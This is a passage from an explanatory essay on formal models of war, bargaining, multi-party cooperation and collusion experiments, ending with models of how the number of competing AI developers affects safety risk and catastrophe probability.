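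The cost of war matters relative to what is at stake. In this example, a cost of 4 is 40 percent of the value of holding the entire stake for ever. A nuclear war would probably exceed that share unless the declining state thought its survival was at stake. A raid on a half-built reactor might cost the attacker very little, which would help explain why Fuhrmann found more than ten attacks on nuclear programmes.

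German leaders in 1914 were in roughly the declining state's position. They feared the growth of Russia's army, and Austria feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia could have promised restraint, but would have had little reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. Fearon does not think this problem alone caused the First World War, because German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down over Serbia. But the problem made them more willing to risk war.

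### How large must the shift be?

Powell found the same pattern in surprise attacks, disputes over strategic territory and preventive wars, and also in models of coups and civil wars. Let $T$ be the value of everything at stake, $R$ and $W$ what the rising and declining states could each get by fighting now, and $R'$ what the rising state could get by fighting next period. The rising state will not accept less than $R'$ then, so it can credibly offer its rival no more than $T - dR'$ today. The declining state fights if $W$ is larger than this, which is the same as

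$$dR' - R > T - (R + W)$$

Peace saves the two rivals what a war would waste. A bargain fails when the rising state's power grows by more than that saving in one period.

Powell's condition is harder to meet than Fearon's. If the declining state has an even chance of winning today and war costs each side 1, that chance must fall by more than about 27 points, rather than 6.7. The thresholds differ because Fearon's rising state makes all the demands and keeps everything the two sides save by avoiding war, whereas Powell's condition leaves it with the least it would accept. For a fall between 7 and 27 points, whether war occurs depends on how the two sides bargain, so the 6.7-point threshold is a poor guide to how easily real wars start.

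Powell also considers wars that permanently destroy a fraction $k$ of the stake. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, war follows when the fall $D$ is greater than $k/(1-k)$. The fall must exceed about 11 points if war would destroy 10 percent of the stake, and 50 points if it would destroy a third. No fall is large enough if war would destroy half.

Even a stable balance may lead to war if it is expensive to maintain. Eisenhower, who later rejected preventive war, wrote in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into dictatorship. In Powell's model, at least one of two patient states prefers to fight if war would destroy less than the two spend on arms, because the winner would no longer have to spend money on defence.

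### Slowing, trading or hiding the shift

Fearon and Powell mostly treat the shift in power as outside the two states' control, like a difference in economic growth. But a rising state that expects an attack has good reason to slow its own rise. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) proved that in a simple model, two states that can negotiate over the sources of their power never fight, however large or fast the coming shift. If the rising state gives up weapons now, its rival doesn't have to rely on a promise of future restraint, because the rising state will be too weak to break one.

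States do make such deals. The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba in 1962, and in 1987 the superpowers agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles. In another of Chadefaux's examples, a concession failed to prevent war. France pulled its troops ten kilometres back from the German border on 30 July 1914, and Germany declared war on it four days later. Chadefaux also names several obstacles to bargaining over power, including domestic politics, third parties and the ease of turning one resource into another. For example, a country that scraps its missiles but keeps its factories can build new ones.

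Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make. If its rival can see the investment perfectly, peace prevails, because the threat of a preventive attack deters the state from investing. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence of an investment.

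The earlier example shows how weak that evidence could be. Suppose the two states now split the stake equally, which is worth 5 to each if it continues, and a war is worth 4. If its rival is secretly arming, a state's chance of winning will drop by 20 points next period and its share will fall to 20 percent, so waiting is worth only 0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3. Attacking is therefore better than waiting if the state thinks the probability of secret arming is above 37 percent. At 40 percent, it would attack even though its rival was probably innocent. An inspection that lowered the probability to 30 percent would make waiting the better choice, even if it didn't prove the rival innocent.

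## Is a bargain harder to keep when more parties must keep it?

If war is costly and two states can divide what they are fighting over, there is always some bargain that both prefer to war, though they may fail to agree on it or keep it. Among three or more states, there may be no such bargain. Each additional party can also make cheating more tempting and harder to punish. But a third party can help, for example by holding two rivals to promises that neither would otherwise believe.

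### Any two against the third

Imagine three equally strong powers that share a prize worth 1. Any two of them are certain to beat the third and can take the whole prize, at a total cost to themselves of $c$. A division into $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ is stable only if every pair already holds at least as much as it could gain by attacking:

$$x_1 + x_2 \geq 1-c, \qquad x_1 + x_3 \geq 1-c, \qquad x_2 + x_3 \geq 1-c$$

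Each share appears in two of these conditions, and the shares add up to 1, so adding the conditions gives $2 \geq 3(1-c)$, or

$$c \geq \frac{1}{3}$$

If attackers would lose less than a third of the prize's value by fighting, no division among three powers is stable. If the prize is worth 1 and the attackers would lose 0.2, two powers that hold 0.67 between them under an equal split could get 0.8, or 0.4 each, by attacking the third. The third power could offer one of them 0.45 to change sides, keeping 0.35 for itself. The abandoned attacker, left with nothing, could then win over the third power by offering it 0.4. The bidding never ends, because the power left out can always offer one of the other two a larger share.

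With five equal powers, any three can beat the other two. An equal split gives any three of them 0.6, and an unequal split gives the three poorest even less, so the cost must be at least 0.4. In general, if the smallest group that can win contains $m$ of the $n$ powers, a stable division requires

$$c \geq 1 - \frac{m}{n}$$

A stable division among four powers requires a cost of only 0.25, because two against two is a stalemate and it takes three to win. A stable division is therefore easier with four powers than with three or five.

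The threshold of one third also holds only if two powers are certain to beat one. If their chance of winning is $q$, the same steps give $c \geq q - 2/3$. At 80 percent, a cost of about 0.13 is enough to keep an equal split stable. At 67 percent, the pair's share of total strength, an equal split is stable however small the cost.

Another assumption is that the two attackers can trust each other to share the spoils as agreed. Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, modelled states that cannot make binding agreements. Systems of two to five states could all be stable, and in one sense three was the most stable number. As in the earlier example of three powers, an attacker's fear of what its ally might take afterwards can protect the victim. Wagner concluded that the system might be less stable if states were better able to make binding agreements, presumably because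 attackers could make them too. Stability here means that states survive, which does not rule out the frequent major wars Motin found in systems of three.

The more stable distributions in Wagner's model are unequal. If the strengths are 6, 3 and 3, the two weaker powers together match the strongest, so neither side can win, and each weaker power must keep the other from falling. A threatened state may be able to create such a distribution by giving up some of its strength. If powers with strengths of 5 and 4 plan to attack a third with 3, the third can transfer 1 to the strongest, making the strengths 6, 4 and 2. The middle power must then protect the weakest, because any further gain would make the strongest power stronger than the other two combined. Powell and the political scientist Emerson Niou each suggested this kind of transfer to Wagner, who replied that it works only if the other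 attacker has no chance to respond.

A state can survive and still lose wealth or power. In a 1989 book, Ordeshook, Niou and Rose call a system stable if no state risks losing its sovereignty. They use "resource stability" for the stricter case in which shares of wealth and power change only because some economies grow faster than others.

A weak state is safer if others may need it to complete a winning coalition. If four states have strengths of 4, 4, 4 and 1, the smallest never makes the difference between winning and losing, so the others don't need to defend it. If their strengths are 4, 2, 2 and 1, the two middle states together can only match the strongest, and they need the smallest to beat it. *The Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2001) found that balancing can protect the resources of even those states that no winning coalition needs, provided that for each threat, a coalition is available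 to deter it.

Such coalitions may be hard to maintain. According to *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014), a network of alliances is "war-stable" only if no country is open to a successful attack, no two unallied countries could make one possible by forming an alliance, and no country could drop an ally without becoming vulnerable. No network meets all three conditions. The last is demanding because it assumes that countries abandon any alliance they do not strictly need for defence, so an alliance that also brought trade might survive.

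In other models, additional parties do not consistently make peace harder to keep. *Multilateral War Bargaining* (Krainin 2014) models three players who have full information and bargain only once. War never happens, but the threat of it determines who allies with whom. *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman 2016) allows any number of countries, whose strength varies partly at random over time. The number of countries has no consistent effect on peace, which is easier to sustain when they are equally strong or when something preserves the existing inequalities in strength.

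These results suggest that the effect of adding a power on stability depends on whether it sides with an attacker or with the victim. They do not establish that five powers are less stable than two or three.

### A dispute that two could have settled

Some disputes are not over a prize to divide but over a policy that affects everyone, such as whether Iran may enrich uranium. In *More dangerous than dyads*, Gallop (2016) places the possible policies on a line. Each state loses more the further the policy is from its favourite point, and the winner of a war sets the policy. The states know each other's strength and preferences, and agreements are perfectly enforceable, so neither of Fearon's main causes of war applies and two states would always settle.

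In one of Gallop's examples, two equally strong states, A and C, disagree over a policy. A wants it set at 0 and C wants it set at 1. If they were alone, each would expect a war to leave the policy 0.5 away from its preference on average, and fighting would add a loss of 0.1, for a total of 0.6. A would therefore accept any policy up to 0.6 and C any policy down to 0.4, so they could settle on anything between 0.4 and 0.6.

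State B is three times as strong as either and wants a policy of 0.1. If A starts a war with B, C will join, and B will have a 60 percent chance of winning. A then expects the policy to be only 0.26 from its favourite on average. Fighting also leaves A worse off by 0.1, so A now rejects any policy above 0.36. C still rejects anything below 0.4, because B would stay out if C attacked A. No policy satisfies both, although A and C alone would have settled.

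In the example, A gets its way by attacking the state that nearly agrees with it, which is odd because in reality A would probably ask that state for help. Gallop also considered a version in which two states can fight as allies and gain extra strength from the alliance. Wars became less likely because alliances deterred attacks, but the wars that still occurred had more participants.

Gallop ran 6,888,000 combinations of preferences, strengths and costs, and 75,051 of them, or about 1.1 percent, ended in war. Disputes with widely spread preferences were usually the most dangerous. The low percentage suggests that three-way bargaining fails only under fairly special conditions, but it doesn't estimate how often such bargaining fails in practice, because real disputes are not a random draw from these combinations.

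Gallop also reports that actual disputes between more than two states led to war about 15 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for disputes between two. For exactly three states the figure was about 10 percent. Part of this difference must come from selection, because serious disputes draw in more states. Multi-party wars are common. According to *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, 40 percent of wars with over 1,000 casualties between 1823 and 2003 involved more than two countries.

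When three states are dividing something each wants for itself, Gallop's model always contains a division that all three prefer to war. This differs from the earlier result about coalitions because Gallop's states gain no extra strength by fighting together, so two of three equal powers have only a two-thirds chance of winning. The two approaches rest on different assumptions about how much strength an alliance adds. That depends on military technology and politics, and can't be determined from either approach.

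One dispute can also lead to war in another. *Two's company* may hold for a state with one enemy, but a state with enemies on both sides can end up fighting both because of uncertainty about one. In *Rationalist Explanations for Two-Front War*, the second enemy may join a war because it fears facing a stronger victor alone, as in the Napoleonic Wars. The state in the middle may also attack one enemy first to be stronger against the other, as in the First World War.

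### How patient must each party be?

Even when a good bargain exists, each party may be tempted to break it. Suppose that $n$ parties share a gain of 1 equally in every period. Any one of them can take the whole gain once, after which cooperation ends forever and everyone gets nothing. If each again values next period's benefits at a fraction $d$ of today's (the discount factor), keeping the bargain is worth $\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1-d}$ and breaking it is worth 1. The parties keep it only if

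$$d \geq 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

The threshold is 0.5 for two parties, 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five. Each party's share shrinks as the group grows, but the reward for cheating stays the same.

This is the situation of firms that compete on price. A firm that slightly undercuts the others wins every customer until they respond. Firms that compete on output face a weaker temptation, because a cheat that produces more than its quota gains only part of the market and drives down the price for itself too. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises and all firms have the same constant costs, the threshold becomes

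$$d \geq \frac{(n+1)^2}{n^2+6n+1}$$

| Parties | Cost of war needed for a stable division | Discount factor needed if a cheat takes everything | Discount factor needed if firms compete on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Sometimes the number of parties makes no difference. In the earlier example of two states racing for military AI, mutual restraint was worth 3, mutual racing 2 and racing alone 4. The threshold is $(4-3)/(4-2)$, or 0.5. It would still be 0.5 with ten states if those payoffs stayed the same.

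The discount factor depends on how quickly the other parties notice cheating and respond, and on how much a government cares about the future. If a benefit a year from now is worth 0.9 of the same benefit today, and the others react within a year, up to ten parties can keep the bargain. If they take two years, the discount factor is $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and at most five can. If they take three years, only three can. Slow detection is therefore more likely to break a bargain among many parties than among a few.

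Patience helps only if a cheat's advantage is temporary. If the cheat can keep a fraction $g$ of the gain in every later period, the threshold rises to

$$d \geq \frac{1 - 1/n}{1-g}$$

When $g$ is larger than $1/n$, no amount of patience is enough to sustain the bargain. The cheat would have to keep more than half the gain permanently if there were two parties, but only a little over a fifth if there were five. Permanent gains may also explain why patience had the opposite effect in Krainin and Wiseman's model, where war became inevitable if countries were patient enough. A victor that eliminates a rival benefits forever and leaves nobody to retaliate.

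### Who cheated, and who will punish?

If an agreement between two parties is broken, a party that has kept its promise knows the other broke it, but in an agreement among five it has four suspects. If each party inspects all the others itself, two parties need two sets of inspections, five need twenty and ten need ninety. A shared inspectorate would reduce this to one set per party, but it could still make mistakes.

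Mistakes matter because innocent parties may abandon an agreement they think somebody has broken. If inspectors wrongly accuse each party with a probability of 5 percent a year, and any accusation ends cooperation, the agreement survives a year with a probability of $0.95^n$. That is 90 percent for two parties and 77 percent for five. To keep it, the parties now need

$$0.95^n \times d \geq 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

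At a discount factor of 0.9, false accusations reduce the largest group that can cooperate from ten parties to three. A more forgiving rule, such as suspending cooperation for a year, would do less damage but also be a weaker deterrent.

Punishment may require a sacrifice from the punisher and benefit everyone else. Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), argued that large groups often fail to provide such shared benefits because each member hopes that others will provide them. Suppose that a victim loses 2 units by punishing a cheat, and that the restored cooperation is worth 5 units to the victims in total. In a group of two, the only victim receives all 5 and will punish. In a group of five, each of the four victims receives 1.25 and would rather leave it to another. But if one victim receives 60 percent of the benefit, or 3, it will act alone. Concentration therefore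 matters as well as number, and a group with one dominant member may enforce its rules better than a smaller group of equals.

Kenneth Oye applied this reasoning to states in *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985). He argued that as the number of states grows, it becomes harder to identify common interests and to recognise and punish cheats. One remedy is to break a large agreement into smaller ones. A state can then withhold benefits from the cheat alone, instead of abandoning an agreement with everybody.

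*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspection can be dangerous because inspectors may learn things that would help their government win a war. An agreement needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather attack or build up its own forces. For example, if it takes a 60 percent chance of detection to deter cheating, but anything over 50 percent would expose too many secrets, no agreement is possible. If inspection revealed nothing of military value besides cheating, some level of inspection would always make a deal worthwhile, however strong the temptation to cheat.

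Iraq before the 2003 invasion is their clearest case. It had ended its weapons programmes by 1996, but proving this would have meant opening Saddam Hussein's palaces and personal security office to inspectors while the United States was trying to overthrow him. He obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

Coe and Vaynman's formal model has only two states, so it does not test the effect of adding more. Their historical cases do show how additional parties can make inspection harder to accept. Between the world wars, Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack. The British navy warned that inspectors might discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and British leaders feared that France would then lose faith in the promise. American officials worried that inspections would reveal to Japan how weak the defences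 in the Philippines were. A state that admits inspectors from several countries has more to fear, because a secret that is harmless for one country to learn may be dangerous for another to learn.

In 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their largest warships, and those limits restrained naval building until the mid-1930s. Warships took years to build and spies could easily see them in the shipyards, so nobody needed inspections. Talks on aircraft and armies failed because countries could quickly build bombers in civilian factories and conscript soldiers. The same rivals could limit warships but not aircraft or armies, which suggests that visibility mattered more than the number of signatories.

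Even two parties may struggle if the weapons are hard to see. The superpowers' first talks on banning intermediate-range missiles made little progress, partly because the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept them itself. Under the eventual treaty, a sensor at one factory could identify banned missiles without revealing the details of other missiles.

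In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that leadership changes and unrest can make adversaries more willing to sign an agreement, because uncertainty about the future gives them a reason to hedge or take a calculated risk. A larger group is likely to have more of these periods, but an agreement among its members also requires more governments to be willing at the same time.

### How third parties can help

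Adding a third state can also prevent a war. In another of Gallop's examples, three equally strong states want policies of 0, 0.5 and 1. The first would rather attack the second than accept a policy above 0.375, and the third would rather attack the first than accept one below 0.4. But the third state would join any war between the first two, which makes attacking the second less attractive and raises the first state's limit to 0.625. A policy between 0.4 and 0.625 therefore satisfies all three. Gallop compares this to Taiwan, where China might attack if it did not expect the United States to intervene.

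A guarantor can solve a commitment problem in a similar way. The rising state in the earlier example could not credibly promise an equal split, because it would later gain by cutting its rival's share from 50 to 20 percent. If a third party could respond to a broken promise by making the rising state lose more than 30 percent of the stake in every later period, the state would no longer gain by breaking it. But the promise is then only as credible as the guarantor's threat, and the guarantor may have its own reasons to stay out.

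Each side in a dispute can tell a mediator what it would accept without revealing it to its opponent, although both may still lie. Coe and Vaynman suggest a similar arrangement for arms inspections, in which a neutral monitor could have full access but report only whether a state was complying. But the United Nations inspectors in Iraq were also supposed to be independent, and the CIA reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The more states that must trust a monitor, the harder it may be to find one they will all accept.

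Several possible guarantors are not necessarily better than one, because each may wait for another to act. If four outsiders each had an independent 40 percent chance of punishing an aggressor, the chance that at least one did would be 87 percent, but each may be less likely to act when others could do it instead. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this problem in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone benefits if somebody acts but each would prefer it to be somebody else. If each outsider would gain twice as much from the punishment as it would lose by carrying it out, a single outsider always acts. When two must decide independently, the chance that neither acts is 25 percent, and with five the chance that nobody acts rises to 42 percent. Choosing one guarantor in advance avoids the problem if that guarantor keeps its word.

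### What happens in the laboratory

Economists have tested the effect of the number of parties in experiments where participants run competing firms and choose how much to produce. If the price is 100 minus total output and production costs nothing, the firms together earn the most by producing 50 units in total. If each firm instead maximised its own profit in a single round, total output would be 67 with two firms, 75 with three and 80 with four. Producing less than this is a form of restraint that economists call collusion, and each firm could profit by producing more.

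*Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) reviews earlier experiments and reports new ones with two, three, four and five firms. Pairs colluded to some extent. Groups of three usually produced about as much as firms would if each pursued only its own profit, and groups of four or five never colluded. Some of the larger groups competed so hard that almost no profit remained. A later experiment gave firms more time, with 1,200 rounds of four seconds each. Pairs eventually became fairly collusive, but no group of four colluded permanently.

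*Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) reviews earlier experiments and reports two new ones, which had 368 participants in total. Collusion fell when the number of firms rose from two to three, and again from three to four. *24*, an experiment on price competition, also found less collusion and lower prices in larger groups. The difference between two and three firms is less robust. It was not statistically significant when the participants were managers in an experiment reported in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*.

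Firms in these markets lack many of the tools that states have. A firm can usually punish a cheat only by producing more or cutting its price, which hurts every firm in the market, as Sonntag and Zizzo (2014) note in *Institutional authority and collusion*. When Roux and Thöni (2015) let participants punish individual firms, larger groups were able to collude. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) found that letting participants talk raised profits whatever the number of firms. Medium-sized groups benefited most, while pairs already did well without talking. Negotiations between governments are more like the experiments that allowed talking, so the failure of groups of four to collude without it is a poor guide to whether four states can keep a treaty.

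In public goods experiments, larger groups do not always cooperate less. Each participant can keep a token, worth 1, or contribute it to a common fund that pays every member a fixed amount for each token contributed. If that amount is 0.3, a contributor loses 0.7 per token, but each contribution is worth 1.2 in total to a group of four and 3 to a group of ten. In 1988, Mark Isaac and James Walker found that groups of ten did not contribute less than groups of four when the payment to each member was the same, although contributions fell when a larger group meant a smaller payment to each. In 1994, with Arlington Williams, they found that groups of 40 and 100 provided the public good more efficiently than groups of 4 and 10.

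Much of the contrast with the market experiments probably comes from what the group is sharing. Firms divide a limited profit, so each new firm reduces the others' shares. Avoiding a nuclear war is closer to a public good, which can benefit another person without leaving less for anyone else. A larger group can also withstand some cheating. At a payment of 0.3, contributors come out ahead only if there are at least four of them, so a single defector is too many in a group of four, but a group of ten can tolerate six.

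Agreements that a single violator can ruin are more fragile. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested this in 1990 with a game in which everyone's earnings depended on the lowest effort in the group. All participants earned most if everyone chose the highest effort, and nobody could then gain by doing less. Most pairs who kept the same partner reached that outcome. Groups of 14 to 16 quickly fell to the lowest effort, because each participant had to worry that at least one of the others would choose a lower effort.

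## Do more competing developers take greater risks with safety?

Mathematical models of AI races deal with accidents caused by racing, not with war. A disaster at one developer harms all the developers, much as one participant's low effort reduced everyone's earnings in Van Huyck's experiments.

A developer that takes slightly more risk is more likely to finish first, but it also makes a disaster more likely. Additional competitors can change both how much the developer gains from the risk and how much of the added danger it has reason to care about. Researchers disagree about the effect of the number of developers largely because they make different assumptions about these two quantities.

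### The first model

The literature starts with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), which models $n$ teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Only the winner's AI affects the outcome. It works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

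A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. If $e$ is 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same safety. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning goes up by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$, so the team gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. It also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of a disaster, but only if it wins, which has a probability of $1/n$. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

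$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Adding teams doesn't change the gain from cutting safety, but it reduces the downside, because a team that will probably lose anyway has less reason to worry about what its own AI would do.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level, $s$, depends on its lead over the second team, $\Delta$. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below $s-\Delta$, and winning would then be worth just below $s-\Delta$ to it. Losing is worth $(1-e)s$. The second team therefore stays behind as long as $s$ is at most $\Delta/e$, so the leader chooses that level. The average lead is $\mu/(n+1)$, which shrinks as the number of teams, $n$, grows.

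The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when $\mu$ is 2 and $e$ is 1:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this example, risk rises with the number of teams in every column. Knowledge also raises risk, because a team that knows it is weak or that a rival is close behind has more reason to cut back on safety.

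More teams can lower the risk in one case, when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the risks, and a larger field makes it less likely that the winner is weak. If capability matters enough compared with safety, this outweighs the extra competition. With $e$ at 0.5 and $\mu$ at 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19 to 44 percent, but with $\mu$ at 5 it lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 percent. Additional teams therefore reduce the risk only where the race is already fairly safe.

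### Why two might be the worst number

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In the paper's model, each of $N$ players chooses how much risk to take with a technology, and the riskiest choice determines the chance of catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and those who took more risk have stronger technology and a better chance of winning.

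When all the players take the same risk, a small increase by one of them improves its chance of winning in proportion to

$$\frac{N-1}{N^2}$$

This is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.09 for ten. In a large field, a slight improvement is less likely to decide who wins. But a player that raises the risk above everyone else's suffers the full catastrophe no matter how many others there are. Adding players therefore reduces the gain from recklessness but leaves most of the harm to the reckless player. Competition is still harmful in this model, since a single developer would be safer than two. But two is the worst number as long as no player values the prize more than it fears the catastrophe.

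Adding a third player has little effect. Suppose the prize is worth a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe, and doubling a player's risk multiplies its odds against any rival by eight. In the safest equilibrium, the chance of a catastrophe is 6.7 percent with two players and 6.1 percent with three. Polborn's formula gives 2.6 percent for ten players, but it accounts only for small increases in risk. At 2.6 percent, a player would gain by roughly doubling its risk. The lowest chance of a catastrophe at which no player would gain this way is about 3.4 percent.

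These cases are also optimistic, because it is always an equilibrium for every player to take the greatest possible risk. A player that holds back alone reduces its chance of winning without making anyone safer. If a small advantage is nearly certain to win the prize, everyone taking the greatest possible risk is the only equilibrium, whatever the number of players.

### One pool of resources

A year later, Polborn and two colleagues published *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which presents a model in which more competitors do make the race more dangerous. (This is Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, not the scholar who studied alliance blocs.) Firms in the model compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources, such as computing power,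 between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put a larger share of it into speed. AGI then arrives sooner on average and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race to build AGI even though building it has a negative expected value for the firm that succeeds. Dziuda explained in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that stays out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

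A made-up example shows how this can be rational. Suppose that AGI is worth 1 to the winner if it goes well, that a catastrophe is worth −2 to every firm, and that the two outcomes are equally likely. Building AGI is then worth −0.5 to the winner on average, so every firm would prefer that nobody built it. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, staying out is worth −1. Entering the race with an even chance of winning is worth −0.75, so the firm enters. With these payoffs, the expected value of winning becomes negative once the chance of a catastrophe exceeds a third. Adding more firms can push the risk past that point by drawing resources away from safety.

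In the model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. When there are few firms, extra resources can also make AGI safer, because firms that want it to succeed spend some of them on safety, but above the critical number of firms they make it more dangerous. Limiting chips could therefore improve safety in a crowded industry and reduce it in a concentrated one. A cautious public project can also improve safety in the model, partly by encouraging private firms to slow down.

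*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar trap, the "suicide region", in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so. They do this because the winner takes nearly everything and all of them share the risk. Holding developers liable for damage and sharing the winner's gains each make the trap less likely.

### How much danger must a month of delay remove?

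*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect of adding labs. The modeled race begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Five percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

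Slowing down reduces danger because safety research continues in the meantime. Gan calls the reduction from one more month of delay the "value of a month". He measures danger as cumulative hazard $H$, which corresponds to a catastrophe probability of $1-e^{-H}$, so a value of 5 percent means another month lowers $H$ by 0.05. In his main calculations, the value of a month is higher when labs are moving faster. Each lab speeds up until the value of a month reaches the lab's hurdle, which is the smallest reduction in danger for which it would accept another month of delay.

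Suppose $N$ equal labs each account for $1/N$ of the industry's hazard. If the value of a month is $V$, a lab that arrives a month earlier adds $V/N$ to the total hazard.

In return it gains in two ways. It receives its profits sooner, which is worth the monthly discount rate $r$. It also has a better chance of winning a commercial prize $P$, on top of the business worth $B$ that every surviving lab keeps. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by $e^k$, where $k$ measures how decisive an early arrival is. For equal labs, one month adds $k\frac{1}{N}\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)$ to the chance of winning. Multiplying by the prize and dividing by the lab's expected value, $P/N+B$, gives the proportional gain. The lab stops speeding up when cost equals gain:

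$$\frac{V}{N} = r + k\,\frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{P}{P+NB}$$

Multiplying by $N$ gives the hurdle:

$$V = Nr + k(N-1)\frac{P}{P+NB}$$

Gan sets $r$ at 0.25 percent a month, $k$ at 0.075 and $P$ at three times $B$, which gives a hurdle of 5.0 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 percent for three and 10.6 percent for four. A rule that binds all the labs would leave their relative positions unchanged, so no lab would win the prize by going faster. Whoever set the rule would also count the whole hazard, so the hurdle for the rule is just $r$.

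| Case | Hurdle (percent a month) | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the race (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 5.0 | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three labs | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four labs | 10.6 | 95% (the maximum) | 15 | 81% |
| Three labs, early arrival half as decisive | 4.5 | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Three labs, early arrival earns no prize | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
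| Three labs under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Gan took the 75 percent assumption and the 18-month race from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose $k$ so that three labs would devote half their computing power to capability. The figures for the other cases follow from those choices, so they are not forecasts.

Gan also reports a version in which the risk with three racing labs is 25 percent and a common rule would lower it to 3.8 percent. With $k$ refitted to that case, the hurdles for two, three and four labs are about 1.1, 1.7 and 2.3 percent a month, so they still roughly double from two labs to four. But the implied contest is much weaker. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by only about 1.1, compared with 2.5 in the main version. The strength of the contest is inferred from an assumed speed and an assumed danger,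 and nobody has measured it in the industry. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, no contest is needed to explain the assumed speed, because labs would spend more than half their computing power on capability without one. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though for broader questions than this.

### What if each lab brings its own danger?

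In Gan's main calculations, the number of labs matters almost entirely because Gan divides the hazard by $N$. A lab's own gain from arriving a month earlier hardly changes, from 2.5 percent with two labs to 2.75 percent with three and 2.66 percent with four. The hurdle rises because each lab counts only a half, a third or a quarter of the industry's danger as its own. Gan divides the hazard this way to isolate the labs' incentives, but it means that four labs are together no more dangerous than one moving at the same speed. It is hard to see why opening a fourth lab would make the other three less likely to lose control of their models.

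In an alternative version, each lab has a fixed hazard of its own, equal to a third of the total for three labs. The hurdle becomes

$$V = 3r + 3k\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\frac{P}{P+NB}$$

This is 7.5 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Each lab added after the third may therefore lead all of them to race slightly less hard, because each has a smaller chance of winning.

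Total risk still rises in all of Gan's calculated cases, from one lab to five, because a catastrophe can start at any lab. If a fourth lab joined and all four worked as fast as the three had, the risk would rise from 75 to 84 percent. The labs slow down instead, but that offsets only part of the increase. This version seems more realistic, and it changes the explanation. Beyond three labs, the danger grows because more labs can have accidents, even though each developer is no more reckless.

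### One lab's restraint, a common rule and open publication

The common rule in the table sets the speed that is best for the labs as a group. It leaves out harm to everyone else, so a government might want a slower pace. Spending 0.06 percent of computing power on capability is close to a halt, and the race ends after 69 months only because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. If the rule could delay the end of the race by no more than a year, it could lower the risk from 75 percent to 47 percent at best.

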